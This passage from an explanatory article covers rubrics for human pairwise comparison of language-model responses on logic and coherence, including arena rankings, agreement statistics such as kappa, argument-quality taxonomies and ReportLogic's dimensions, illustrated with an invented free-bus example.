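# Rubrics for human comparison of two language-model responses on logic, argument and coherence

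## What a comparison rubric is and what it has to do

A comparison rubric is a written guide for people who decide which of two texts is better. It lists the qualities to judge, a question about each one, and the answers a reviewer may give. Researchers and companies use such rubrics to compare responses from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some rubrics cover tone, safety or factual accuracy. Others cover logical quality, meaning whether a response answers the question, is coherent, presents its ideas in an order the reader can follow, and gives reasons that support its conclusion.

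Comparison rubrics are used in pairwise comparison, in which someone writes a query, two language models each write a response, and a reviewer reads both and gives a verdict. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a simple version, which ran for four days at a research conference in San Francisco and online. A visitor typed a question, two models answered side by side, and the visitor voted for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site showed the models' names only after the vote. Of the 1,291 votes that passed the organizers' checks, 1,003 were for one of the two answers, 159 were for a tie and 129 were for "both are bad".

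An example query is "Should our city of 200,000 people make its buses free?" The example, including the city and its figures, is invented.

Response A:

> Yes, the city should make its buses free. The change would cost about $4 million a year.
>
> **Traffic**
>
> When other cities dropped their fares, ridership rose sharply. Therefore, free buses would reduce traffic here too.
>
> **Fairness**
>
> Moreover, free buses would help residents on low incomes, because fares take a larger share of what they earn.
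>
> **Funding**
>
> The bus system has a budget of $12 million a year. To replace the fares, the city would have to find half of that sum. Consequently, it should phase the change in over two years.

Response B:

> Discussions of this question usually start with farebox recovery, which free buses would reduce to zero. Ridership would probably grow, as it did in other cities that stopped charging. But most of the new riders there had walked before and only a few had driven, so free buses took few cars off the road. Drivers respond more to the price of parking, because they pay it on every car trip. So the city should not make its buses free unless it also raises its parking charges.

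A reviewer could instead give each response a mark out of ten, but would then have to decide what a seven means. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how reviewers read, notes that preferences vary less from person to person than ratings do, though they still vary a good deal.

Comparing every pair of texts can take longer than rating each text once. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had people evaluate the same eight texts by different methods. Participants who compared all 28 possible pairs needed 61 minutes on average, while those who rated the texts one at a time needed 26. Each comparison was quicker than each rating (about 2.2 minutes against 3.3), but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of texts. Three of the five participants who did the comparisons called the work tedious or exhausting,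 and some started skimming. The second-place model also differed between the two methods, although with five people per method that could easily be chance.

### Uses of the verdicts

The most visible use is ranking. Arena, a public website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023, shows its users two anonymous responses and has them vote for the better one. By June 2026 they had submitted more than 10 million votes, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. In that method each language model has a strength, which is a positive number, and the chance that model *a* beats model *b* is

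strength of *a* / (strength of *a* + strength of *b*)

A model of strength 3 should therefore beat a model of strength 1 in three votes out of four. A computer looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and ranks the models by them.

The resulting number is only as informative as the votes behind it. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's arena, which uses the same method, and warns that the ranking depends on who chooses to vote and what they ask. It presents the ranking as a picture of users' relative preferences and explicitly not as a measure of performance on particular tasks.

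Developers also train models on verdicts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reviewers first compare pairs of responses. A second program, the reward model, then learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model. If reviewers favored long responses, or responses with headings, the reward model can learn that preference, and the language model will then write that way.

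The remaining use is to check automated judges. Careful human comparison is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model do the comparing, and they need human verdicts to check its judgments. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) did this for long research reports that language models had written from web sources. They paid human reviewers about $28 per pair of reports. They then gave the same pairs to 16 language models, and counted a model as right only if it picked the reviewers' winner in both orders of presentation. On one set of 102 pairs, the models' success rates ranged from 43% to 74%. These rates measure agreement with the reviewers, so if the reviewers had judged by the wrong quality, a model would have scored best by doing the same.

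### What "which is better?" leaves open

Suppose two people are told only to choose the better of the two bus responses, and one picks A while the other picks B. The first may have wanted a prompt answer, and the second may have cared about where the new riders came from. Either may have favored the conclusion they already held. Nobody can tell from the votes alone whether the two people disagree about the responses or judged them by different criteria.

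A more specific adjective does not solve this. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful", the word in many instructions to reviewers, means informative to one reviewer, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. *Tracing How Annotators Think* gives an example in which a reviewer had to pick the more helpful reply to somebody who wanted interesting flavorings for beef patties. One reply suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other listed mayonnaise and mustard and added an odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon. The reviewer chose the second reply, and estimates of where the reviewer had looked were concentrated on the odd remark. The verdict does not show whether the remark counted for or against the reply.

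*Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements of this sort to mostly sensible causes, only some of which concern logic. Reviewers differ over how a response should be organized, how much expertise it should assume in the reader, and whether a refusal was appropriate. They also miss errors, or notice the same error and weigh it differently.

Researchers have tried to work out the reasons behind overall scores afterwards. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), reviewers gave each response an overall score and also marked ten types of error. In a regression estimating how much each type of error lowered the score, only six of the ten had an effect. Refusing the request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it less than their importance would suggest. A self-contradictory response therefore won't necessarily get a low score.

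Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, worked on a far larger scale, with 1.3 million pairwise preferences between long answers to questions. On a sample of 5,074 pairs, they tested which of nine qualities predicted the winner, and coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that people reward logic unprompted. Many of the preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counted as preferred if it was posted later than its rival and still got a higher score. A language model scored the answers for coherence and completeness. The result shows which qualities tend to go with winning, but not what a particular voter had in mind.

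The bare question is still useful when one response is clearly better than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that reviewers probably have stable preferences in those cases. The question works less well for pairs like the bus responses, where each has something the other lacks. For those pairs, the rubric has to specify in advance what the reviewer is comparing.

### The parts of a rubric

The word "rubric" comes from *ruber*, Latin for red, because medieval monks began each major section of a copied book with a large red letter. It came to mean a section heading, and by the 1970s specialists in educational testing were using it for the rules by which they scored students' essays. *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997), by the testing specialist James Popham, gives the classic account of a rubric's parts. A rubric has evaluative criteria (such as organization or supporting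 detail), a description of each level of quality on each criterion, and a scoring strategy. The strategy is holistic if the scorer weighs everything together in one judgement, and analytic if the scorer judges each criterion separately.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, keeps this distinction and adds a finer type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response gives a date. The survey treats the holistic kind more as a forerunner of rubrics than as a full example, because it doesn't divide the overall judgement into parts. Rubrics for comparing logic are mostly analytic. Both bus responses give reasons for their conclusions, so asking whether reasons are present would not separate them, and the reviewer has to decide which response gives better reasons.

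Comparison also changes what the rubric must contain. A teacher scoring one essay at a time needs to know what earns four points and what earns three. A reviewer comparing two responses can do without these levels but needs to know what to compare and what a difference looks like. Zhao and colleagues' ReportLogic covers both.

A comparison rubric starts with dimensions, the separate qualities on which the reviewer compares the responses. ReportLogic has eight dimensions, ranging from whether a report addresses the task to how it handles counterarguments, and gives each a short definition. A definition alone is abstract. For example, "Key claims have sufficient and relevant evidence" is a clear enough aim, but it does not specify which claim the reviewer should look at or what would count as evidence for it.

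A rubric item is the concrete question a reviewer uses to judge one dimension. In the sample item that Zhao and colleagues print, the query is about a carbon tax, and the reviewer has to decide which response gives more specific evidence that such a tax reduces emissions and explains how the evidence justifies the conclusion. The item includes a short good example, which cites data from particular countries or empirical studies and explains how the tax changes companies' incentives, and a short bad one, which only states that a carbon tax works. It ends with a list of things to look for in the text, such as data, references to studies, and explicit links between evidence and conclusion. The rubric is instance-specific because this item is written for one query and one pair of responses, whereas a fixed rubric has the same wording for every pair.

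The rubric must also list the available verdicts. ReportLogic's reviewers choose between A, B and a tie, once for each dimension and once overall. Visitors to *RSI Arena* had a fourth option, "both are bad", which distinguishes a tie between two poor answers from a tie between two good ones.

A comparison rubric also includes a procedure, because reviewers answering the same questions in a different order could reach different verdicts. A reviewer who has already chosen a favorite may let that choice influence how they judge the separate dimensions. In ReportLogic, three trained reviewers work on each pair independently. They read the query and the background material first, then compare the two reports dimension by dimension, and choose an overall verdict only at the end. They also check each item before they use it, and send it back if its examples do not match its question. The majority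 verdict stands unless all three reviewers differ or their disagreement points to a real ambiguity, in which case an expert rereads the whole case and decides.

A document can have all these parts and still give no guidance. In an article for ASCD, Popham mocks published rubrics for describing the best work as "superior", which is circular. Asking which response is "more logical" has the same fault, because it repeats the reviewer's question without explaining how to answer it.

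### Reliability and validity

A rubric has to be reliable and valid. It is reliable if different reviewers, or the same reviewer on two occasions, reach the same verdict on the same pair of responses. It is valid if the verdicts reflect the quality the rubric is meant to measure.

Reliability is the easier of the two to measure. The simplest measure is raw agreement, which is the share of reviewer pairs who gave the same verdict on the same two responses. With three reviewers, a unanimous verdict scores 1. A two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. If all three reviewers differ, the score is 0.

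Raw agreement flatters the reviewers, since people who choose at random will often agree too. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers judge ten pairs of responses and never choose a tie. This table counts their verdicts:

| | Second reviewer chose A | Second reviewer chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer chose A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
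| First reviewer chose B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

They agree on 4 + 3 = 7 of the ten pairs, so observed agreement is 0.7. For chance agreement, keep each reviewer's habits but remove any connection between them. The first chooses A half the time and the second chooses A six times in ten, so both would choose A in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of cases. Both would choose B in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.50, and

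kappa = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

The reviewers' seven matches out of ten cover 40% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, which is a kappa of 0.40. Kappa also depends on the number of possible verdicts. If both reviewers had spread their choices evenly over A, B and tie, chance agreement would have been one third, and the same seven matches would have given a kappa of 0.55.

For three or more reviewers, Zhao and colleagues use a version called Fleiss' kappa. The formula is the same, but observed agreement is the average over all pairs of reviewers, and chance agreement is calculated from how often the whole group used each verdict. Real figures can resemble those in the small case above. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Raw agreement was 71.4%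 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which together imply a chance agreement of 50%.

Two studies with similar raw agreement can differ in kappa. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares the majority vote of three automated judges with the human majority. The two majorities agreed in 69.2% of cases, about two points below the experts' figure, but kappa was 0.30 because chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. The margin of error on that kappa is roughly 0.2 either way. Kappa also misleads when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, yet kappa was 0.

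Validity has no such formula, and high agreement does not establish it. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that a reviewer who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may sincerely give the same verdict every time, yet measure something other than what the researchers intended. A whole group can do the same. If every reviewer judged the carbon-tax item by counting the numbers in each response, kappa could reach 1, but the verdicts would measure only those counts.

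Trying to increase agreement can push a rubric in that direction. Popham noted that detailed scoring rules and task-specific criteria make scorers more likely to agree, but advised teachers who had to choose between agreement and usefulness in teaching to choose usefulness. The writer of a comparison rubric has a different purpose but is also tempted to favor agreement, since "which response cites more sources?" will produce fewer disputes than "which response supports its conclusion better?" Low agreement does not show that a rubric measures something deeper. When two reviewers give opposite verdicts on the same item, either at least one of them has misjudged the quality it names, or the item does not define that quality clearly enough.

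If reviewers share a misreading of a criterion, asking them again will not reveal it, because they will repeat it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing reviewers about how they understood the criterion and testing statistically whether different groups of reviewers respond differently to the same item.

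## What "logical quality" means

Reviewers will not share an understanding of "logical quality" unless someone defines it for them, because the term has several definitions. Logicians ask whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Argumentation theorists, who study the arguments people actually make, also ask whether the premises deserve belief and whether the argument helps to settle a dispute. ReportLogic (Zhao and colleagues) defines logical quality by whether a reader can check the reasoning. A response can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

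### Validity

An argument is formally valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. "Every bus in the city is electric, and the number 4 is a bus in the city, so the number 4 is electric" is valid, even if half the buses run on diesel. A sound argument is valid and has true premises.

An argument is either valid or invalid, but few arguments in ordinary prose are valid. Both responses in the bus example argue from what happened in other cities, and neither conclusion follows with certainty because this city may differ from the others. A reviewer who required validity would have to fail both responses, so the standard wouldn't help in choosing between them.

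Adding a premise can make either argument valid. Response A infers less traffic from higher bus ridership, so a premise such as "whatever raises bus ridership reduces traffic" would make its argument valid. But the argument would then depend on whether that premise is believable, which checking validity doesn't establish.

Most everyday arguments are defeasible, meaning the premises support the conclusion but new information could overturn it. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed theories about such arguments and found broad agreement that cogency is the logical standard for them.

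### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

The survey led to a taxonomy of 15 qualities: overall quality, three main qualities, and the eleven parts of those three.

| Main quality | An argument has it if | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it | local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | it persuades the audience or strengthens their agreement | credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
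| Reasonableness (dialectic) | it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

"Local" refers to the link between premises and their own conclusion, and "global" to the argument's place in the wider debate. A premise is locally relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion, and an argument is globally relevant if it helps people settle the issue. Premises are locally sufficient if together they make it rational to draw the conclusion. Global sufficiency requires the author to rebut only the counterarguments they could have anticipated, since the possible objections may be endless.

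The parts of effectiveness concern presentation. Credibility makes the author worth believing, and emotional appeal makes the audience more open to the argument. Clarity means correct, unambiguous language without needless complexity or digression. Appropriate language is proportionate to the issue. Good arrangement puts the issue, the arguments and the conclusion in the right order.

Cogency requires acceptable premises rather than true ones, because the truth is often unclear. A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief. Wachsmuth and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an argument against the death penalty: everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life, and an execution violates it. The inference is good and the language is clear. Some readers will still reject the premise about rights, and others will accept it but think something else should decide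 the debate.

In this taxonomy, only cogency belongs to logic. A rubric that assessed only cogency would leave out the order of ideas, which falls under effectiveness, and the treatment of counterarguments, which falls under reasonableness.

### Auditability

Zhao and colleagues define logical quality as auditability, the extent to which a reader can trace, understand and verify the analysis. They chose this definition because people use research reports to make decisions. Tracing an analysis means seeing its central position and how each section contributes to it. Understanding it means following the steps without supplying missing context. Verifying it means checking the conclusions against the stated evidence and reasoning.

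Each of these activities corresponds to a layer of the taxonomy, which groups the eight dimensions as follows:

| Layer | Dimension | What the reviewer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-logic (trace) | Task alignment and claim clarity | Whether the response takes a clear position that answers the query |
| | Global coherence | Whether the sections have clear roles in one line of thought |
| | Internal consistency | Whether definitions, figures and positions stay compatible |
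| Expositional logic (understand) | Concept introduction and logical transition | Whether the reader gets the necessary background before new ideas |
| | Local coherence | Whether neighboring sentences and paragraphs connect in meaning |
| Structural logic (verify) | Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Whether specific, relevant evidence supports the main claims |
| | Warrants and causal reasoning | Whether the response explains why the evidence supports the conclusion |
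| | Qualifiers and counterpoints | Whether the response limits its claims and deals with objections |

The expositional layer draws on the linguists Michael Halliday and Christian Matthiessen, especially the principle that a text should move from given to new information. The structural layer draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of how claims, evidence and warrants fit together. Zhao and colleagues don't name a theory for the macro layer.

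An argument must be more explicit to be auditable than to be cogent. The death-penalty argument never states its conclusion, but readers easily infer it, so the argument can be cogent and still score poorly on claim clarity.

ReportLogic's definition also differs slightly from its dimensions. A response that sets out a bad argument in full, so that any reader can see exactly where it fails, is auditable in the ordinary sense of the word. It would still lose on evidence and causal reasoning, because those dimensions require support to be good as well as visible. ReportLogic therefore measures both transparency and cogency, and a reviewer who took "auditable" to mean only "transparent" would misapply half of the structural layer.

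The two taxonomies partly overlap. ReportLogic's evidence dimension combines local relevance with local sufficiency, and its counterpoints dimension is close to global sufficiency. Global coherence, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a logical quality, resembles arrangement, which Wachsmuth and colleagues treat as rhetorical. Credibility and emotional appeal have no counterpart in ReportLogic.

### Four neighboring qualities

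Logical quality is easy to confuse with truth, persuasiveness, helpfulness and fluency because good responses tend to have all of them. Short invented answers to the bus query can show how these qualities differ.

> The city's buses are already free. So a decision to make them free would cost nothing.

The premise is false because the city does charge fares, but the conclusion follows from it, so the answer is valid. It is not cogent for a reader who knows about the fares, because that reader has good reason to reject the premise. ReportLogic leaves out factual correctness, so under its approach the false premise alone should not count against the response. A rubric has to state which of these policies applies, or one reviewer will penalize the error while another ignores it. A rubric that leaves out factual correctness can still penalize contradictions. If a response gives two figures that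 cannot both be true, the reviewer can see the fault without looking anything up.

> Picture a nurse at six in the morning, counting coins in the rain while a half-empty bus waits. A decent city would not ask that of her.

This may persuade more readers than a table of ridership figures would, but it gives no reason to prefer free buses for everyone to, say, a cheap pass for people on low incomes. The emotion is not itself a fault, and some theorists defend emotional appeals as a way of preparing an audience to consider an argument. If the response went on to show how much low-paid workers spend on fares, the example of the nurse would illustrate a reason. The reviewer should ask what the passage supports and leave aside how moving it is.

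> No. Charge more for parking instead.

A correct answer given without reasons might be the most helpful response for a mayor with one minute to spare, but it contains no reasoning to check. Whether that is a logical fault depends on the query, since someone who asks when the last bus leaves needs only a time. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only queries that call for analysis from several angles and discarding those that a short factual reply would settle. A rubric for mixed queries has to specify when a response must give reasons.

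> Free bus not make less cars. New riders was walking before, only few was driving. When walker takes bus, no car goes away. So if city want less cars, must make parking cost more also.

Language errors reduce logical quality only where they hide a step or make it ambiguous. Response B's grammar is poor, but the reader can follow nearly every step, including why more riders need not mean fewer cars. Response A is fluent but leaves that step out.

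Rubric writers disagree about this last boundary, as two coherence rubrics from October 2026 show. Both come from experiments in which researchers steered a language model's behavior and then had another language model, rather than people, score whether the responses were still coherent.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, define coherence as intelligibility, readable grammar, connected ideas and a consistent train of thought. They exclude factual accuracy, so an answer full of fabricated claims can score 100 out of 100. They wrote this rubric to replace one that contradicted itself. Under the old rubric, only answers without hallucinations (made-up facts) could get the top score, yet a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. Its instructions to the judge were also to ignore whether the answer was "logical", which separates coherence from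 logic.

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) also excludes correctness, but it scores grammar, fluency and vocabulary together with consistency and the links between sentences. A response with multiple grammar errors scores from 25 to 44, and a score of 85 or more requires excellent grammar. The clumsy bus argument would do badly on this rubric but could do well on Razdan and Balamurugan's, because their top score requires only that the answer be intelligible and its ideas clearly connected.

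Neither rubric would help much in comparing two competent responses. Razdan and Balamurugan report that 872 of their 960 responses received the full 100 points. Such a scale can identify incoherent text, but most pairs of ordinary responses would tie.

### Whether reviewers can tell the qualities apart

Reviewers can give nearly the same ratings to qualities that are defined differently. Wachsmuth and colleagues tested their taxonomy on 320 posts from online debates about 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. In a pilot, seven of them rated 20 comments using simple guidelines and agreed poorly. After they discussed the results and refined the guidelines, three of them rated all 320 posts on the 15 qualities, from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

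Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement as kappa does, except that on an ordered scale it counts a small difference between ratings as less of a disagreement than a large one. For the 304 posts that all three experts considered arguments, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Cogency reached 0.44 and reasonableness 0.50, while the five parts of effectiveness lay between 0.26 and 0.39. These figures overstate agreement among the three experts, because each one comes from whichever two agreed most on that quality.

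All three experts gave the same global sufficiency score for 45% of the posts, a higher share than for any other quality, yet alpha was only 0.27. Few posts rebutted any counterargument, so 231 of the 304 had a majority score of 1, and such lopsided scores distort alpha as they do kappa. The low alpha may be due as much to the posts as to the definition.

The experts' scores for the main qualities were also correlated. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, cogency correlated at 0.81 with effectiveness and 0.78 with reasonableness, and effectiveness correlated at 0.75 with reasonableness. The qualities themselves may be related, since people who reason well may also write persuasively and deal fairly with the other side. Or the experts may have formed one impression of each post and let it influence every score. The correlations alone don't show which explanation is right.

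Length may be a further cause. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained a statistical model to predict the same experts' scores from features of the text. Measures of length alone predicted overall quality with an average error of 0.36 points, compared with 0.45 for always guessing the mean. Adding features of style, evidence and content did not improve the predictions. Some link between length and scores is likely because longer posts have more room for reasons, but the result does not show how much the scores depended on those reasons.

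Reviewers can sometimes judge an argument's logic separately from its effectiveness. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020), people with advanced degrees in linguistics rated arguments on a five-point scale. One post defended censorship on the ground that free speech would let people challenge "Our Leader". Two of the raters gave it 4 for cogency, but for effectiveness one gave it 1 and the other 5. Only the rater who gave it 5 had read the post as irony. A single overall score would have hidden their agreement about the logic and the reason they disagreed about effectiveness.

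The raters still had trouble distinguishing the parts in the full list of 15, so Lauscher and colleagues kept only overall quality and the three main qualities as scores and turned the parts into questions for the raters to think about.

### Ratings and spontaneous reasons

Experts might also be applying distinctions that matter only to theorists. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Argumentation Quality Assessment* by comparing the expert ratings with reasons that other people gave without using any theory.

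The reasons came from an earlier project by Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych. Online workers read pairs of debate posts, chose the more convincing post in each pair and explained why in their own words, without guidelines. Habernal and Gurevych grouped the explanations into 17 types, such as "off-topic" or "well thought through", and had workers apply these labels to thousands of pairs. In one pair, both posts argued that the common good matters more than personal pursuits. One cited Thomas Edison and Martin Luther King, and the other said that it is better to give than to receive. The workers preferred the post with the examples and described it as more credible and better thought through.

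For 736 of the pairs, both posts also had expert ratings, so the researchers could check whether the preferred post had the higher rating on each quality. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when preferences and ratings usually agree. The overall preference matched overall quality best, at 0.64, and emotional appeal worst, at 0.38. Separate ratings on a three-point scale therefore predicted a good share of the choices other people made.

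Many of the workers' specific reasons also matched the experts' ratings. When workers called the losing post abusive, the experts' ratings of global acceptability always favored the winner (tau 1.00, from 34 pairs). "Unclear" correlated with clarity at 0.91, and "well thought through" with cogency at 0.75. Surprisingly, "no credible evidence" reached only 0.52 with credibility. The values for individual reasons run high because the calculation used only pairs where a worker gave that reason, and people mention a fault when it is obvious.

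The local and global qualities were the hardest to separate. "Off-topic" correlated equally with local and global relevance, at 0.95. "Irrelevant reasons" correlated more strongly with global relevance (tau 0.71) than with local relevance (0.45), though it sounds like a complaint about local relevance. "Insufficient reasoning" also correlated more strongly with global sufficiency than with local sufficiency. Each of these reasons applied to no more than 16 pairs, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the difficulty is understandable, since a reader who finds a reason irrelevant may not care whether it is irrelevant to the author's conclusion or to the question under debate.

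In the other half of the study, 102 lay reviewers rated the 304 posts on all 15 qualities, with ten ratings per post. The researchers averaged these ratings and compared them with the experts' average. Alpha was 0.54 for appropriateness, 0.53 for arrangement and 0.43 for overall quality. It was 0.27 for cogency, 0.18 for local sufficiency and −0.17 for global sufficiency, which is worse than chance. Giving more weight to consistent reviewers raised the last three figures to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.19.

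Wachsmuth and colleagues' conclusion that lay reviewers do almost as well as experts is fair for overall quality but generous for the logical core. Simple averages of the lay ratings were closest to the experts' ratings on a post's tone and order, and much further away on whether its reasons were enough. Averages from small groups were also unstable. When the researchers split the ten ratings into two groups of five, agreement with the experts on cogency was 0.38 for one group's average and 0.05 for the other's.

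Better instructions may improve agreement between lay reviewers and experts. When Lauscher and colleagues had new lay reviewers rate 200 of the same posts with their simplified guidelines, agreement with the original experts rose to 0.46 for cogency and 0.55 for overall quality. They had changed the wording, the interface and the number of scores, so it is unclear which change mattered.

### The case for separate dimensions

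If cogency and effectiveness correlate at 0.81, a single question may be enough to pick the better response. Separate questions help when the purpose is to improve a response, because qualities that usually go together can still differ in a particular case, and the repair depends on which one failed. A response with good evidence in a confusing order needs rearranging, while a well-ordered response with no evidence needs research. Zhao and colleagues object to single scores because they combine different kinds of faults and give little indication of what went wrong.

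The correlation leaves some room for this. Two ratings that correlate at 0.81 share about two thirds of their variation. The remaining third could reflect real differences between the qualities, but with alphas below 0.5, a good deal of it is probably error.

A more direct test is to damage one quality on purpose. Zhao and colleagues sampled 300 reports and had a language model weaken a single dimension of each, for example by removing the link between a cause and its effect. Two trained annotators checked that the other dimensions remained intact. Automated judges then compared each damaged report with its original, and the researchers measured how far each judge limited its penalty to the damaged dimension. OpenAI's o3 did this best on most dimensions. Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 often penalized the report on several other dimensions too, similar to the halo effect in human reviewers. The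 experiment shows that a fault can affect one dimension alone and that an automated judge can locate it, but it did not test human reviewers.

Judging each dimension separately also revealed differences between language models. When ReportLogic's automated judge compared reports by 16 models, Gemini 3 Pro was relatively strong on organization and exposition and less dominant on evidence and reasoning. GPT-5 and o3 showed roughly the opposite pattern. A developer who saw only overall win rates would not know which dimensions to work on.

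None of this justifies a long list of dimensions. When reviewers repeatedly confuse two qualities, as they do with local and global relevance, a rubric can merge them with little loss and still mention the distinction for reviewers to consider.

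## Judging the whole text: task alignment, global coherence and consistency

ReportLogic's macro-logic layer covers three qualities that a reviewer must read the whole response to judge: task alignment (whether it answers the query), global coherence (whether its parts belong together) and internal consistency (whether its figures agree). Other problems, such as an unexplained term or a missing reason, can be spotted within one paragraph.

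A response can have one of these qualities without the others. Zhao and colleagues give a sample verdict on two reports about why the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, displaced older neural networks. The reports tie on task alignment because both give a direct answer and keep to it. Report B wins on global coherence because it organizes its explanation around the design's advantages and is easier to follow as a whole.

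### Task alignment

A response is aligned with its task if it states a clear central claim that answers the query, puts that claim somewhere prominent, and stays on topic. ReportLogic accepts either the beginning or the end as prominent.

The reviewer first notes what kind of answer the query needs, such as a yes or no, a choice between options or an explanation. The reviewer then writes each response's answer in one sentence, using only what the response states. If the reviewer has to assemble that sentence from remarks in different paragraphs, the response has no clear claim.

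The sentence also reveals when a well-organized response answers a slightly different question. Suppose a third response to the bus query describes how several cities abolished their fares, from the council vote to the first year's ridership. Its answer in one sentence is "A city can abolish fares within two years if it finds the money," but the query asked whether the city should. This response could be the best organized of the three and still lose on task alignment. Reviewers can easily miss this fault because every paragraph is about free buses, so they should check that the response answers the question, not just that it covers the same topic.

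Some queries have more than one reading. "What is a transformer?" could be about electrical equipment or neural networks. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had a language model classify 3,580 queries from five benchmarks. Fewer than 2% were ambiguous in this way. Far more left out something a good answer depends on. About 18% lacked essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?", and about 19% depended on opinions or values.

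Malaviya and colleagues then supplied the missing context as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Human reviewers compared responses from three pairs of language models, with 100 queries per pair and three reviewers per comparison. When both the models and the reviewers had the context, the share of verdicts that matched the majority rose from 66% to 75% for one pair. It rose by three and five percentage points for the other two, which could be chance. Reviewers with context also had to check each response against every follow-up answer before they chose, which may explain part of the gain.

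Context reversed the ranking in two of the three pairs when both the models and the reviewers had it. Reviewers preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context, but GPT-4o by 53% to 33% with it. They preferred Jamba 1.5 Large to Gemma 2 27B by 54% to 39% without context, but Gemma by 49% to 34% with it. When only the reviewers had the context, they still preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash by 51% to 41% and Jamba by 50% to 37%. The reversals therefore seem to come mainly from the new responses the models wrote using the context, rather than from a change in how people judged.

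If the rubric's writer knows what the user meant, the rubric should include it. Otherwise the reviewer should accept any reasonable reading that the response makes plain, and judge the answer against that reading. A response may also answer each reading separately. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a language model that pairs every interpretation with its own answer. Annotators checked 172 such pairs and found that the interpretation fitted the answer in about 91% of their judgments. They were told to ignore whether the answer was correct, since a user can quickly reject a wrong answer if the reading behind it is visible. The reviewer shouldn't mark down such a response for making a separate central claim for each reading.

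ReportLogic's wording calls for a central position, which makes it harder to apply when a response rightly declines to take a side. "Evidence from other cities can't settle whether free buses would reduce traffic here, so the city should run a trial first" is a position. "Yes if the aim is to help poorer residents, no if the aim is to reduce traffic" is also one. But "There are strong arguments on both sides, and the city must weigh them" would fit almost any dispute. Reviewers should check whether the response explains why it does not choose, or what the choice depends on. ReportLogic provides little evidence of how reviewers treat such answers to political questions, because Zhao and colleagues removed queries about real-world politics, government and ideology. A rubric for those queries should state that a reasoned refusal to choose counts as an answer.

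### Global coherence

ReportLogic defines global coherence by the roles and order of a response's parts. An analysis might move from background to problem, analysis and conclusion, while a comparison might set out the options, evaluate them and conclude. The parts should follow a single line of thought, and the conclusion should match what came before it.

Other rubrics treat organization as a matter of presentation. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) has annotators give a single readability score from 0 to 10, which covers logical structure, bias, and presentation (including fluency and conciseness). *LiveResearchBench* (2025) pairs organization with presentation and assesses consistency separately. In a combined score, polished prose can make up for sections that don't belong together.

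The linguist Rachel Giora (1985) made the "one thread" metaphor more precise in *What's a Coherent Text?*, using a short text about three children. Ronit is never home because she lives near school. School is the center of the kids' social life. Uri has missed a lot of school this year and never showed up at tennis either. Orit too has stopped playing chess. Each sentence connects with the one before it, so the text is locally coherent, but nobody could say what the whole text is about.

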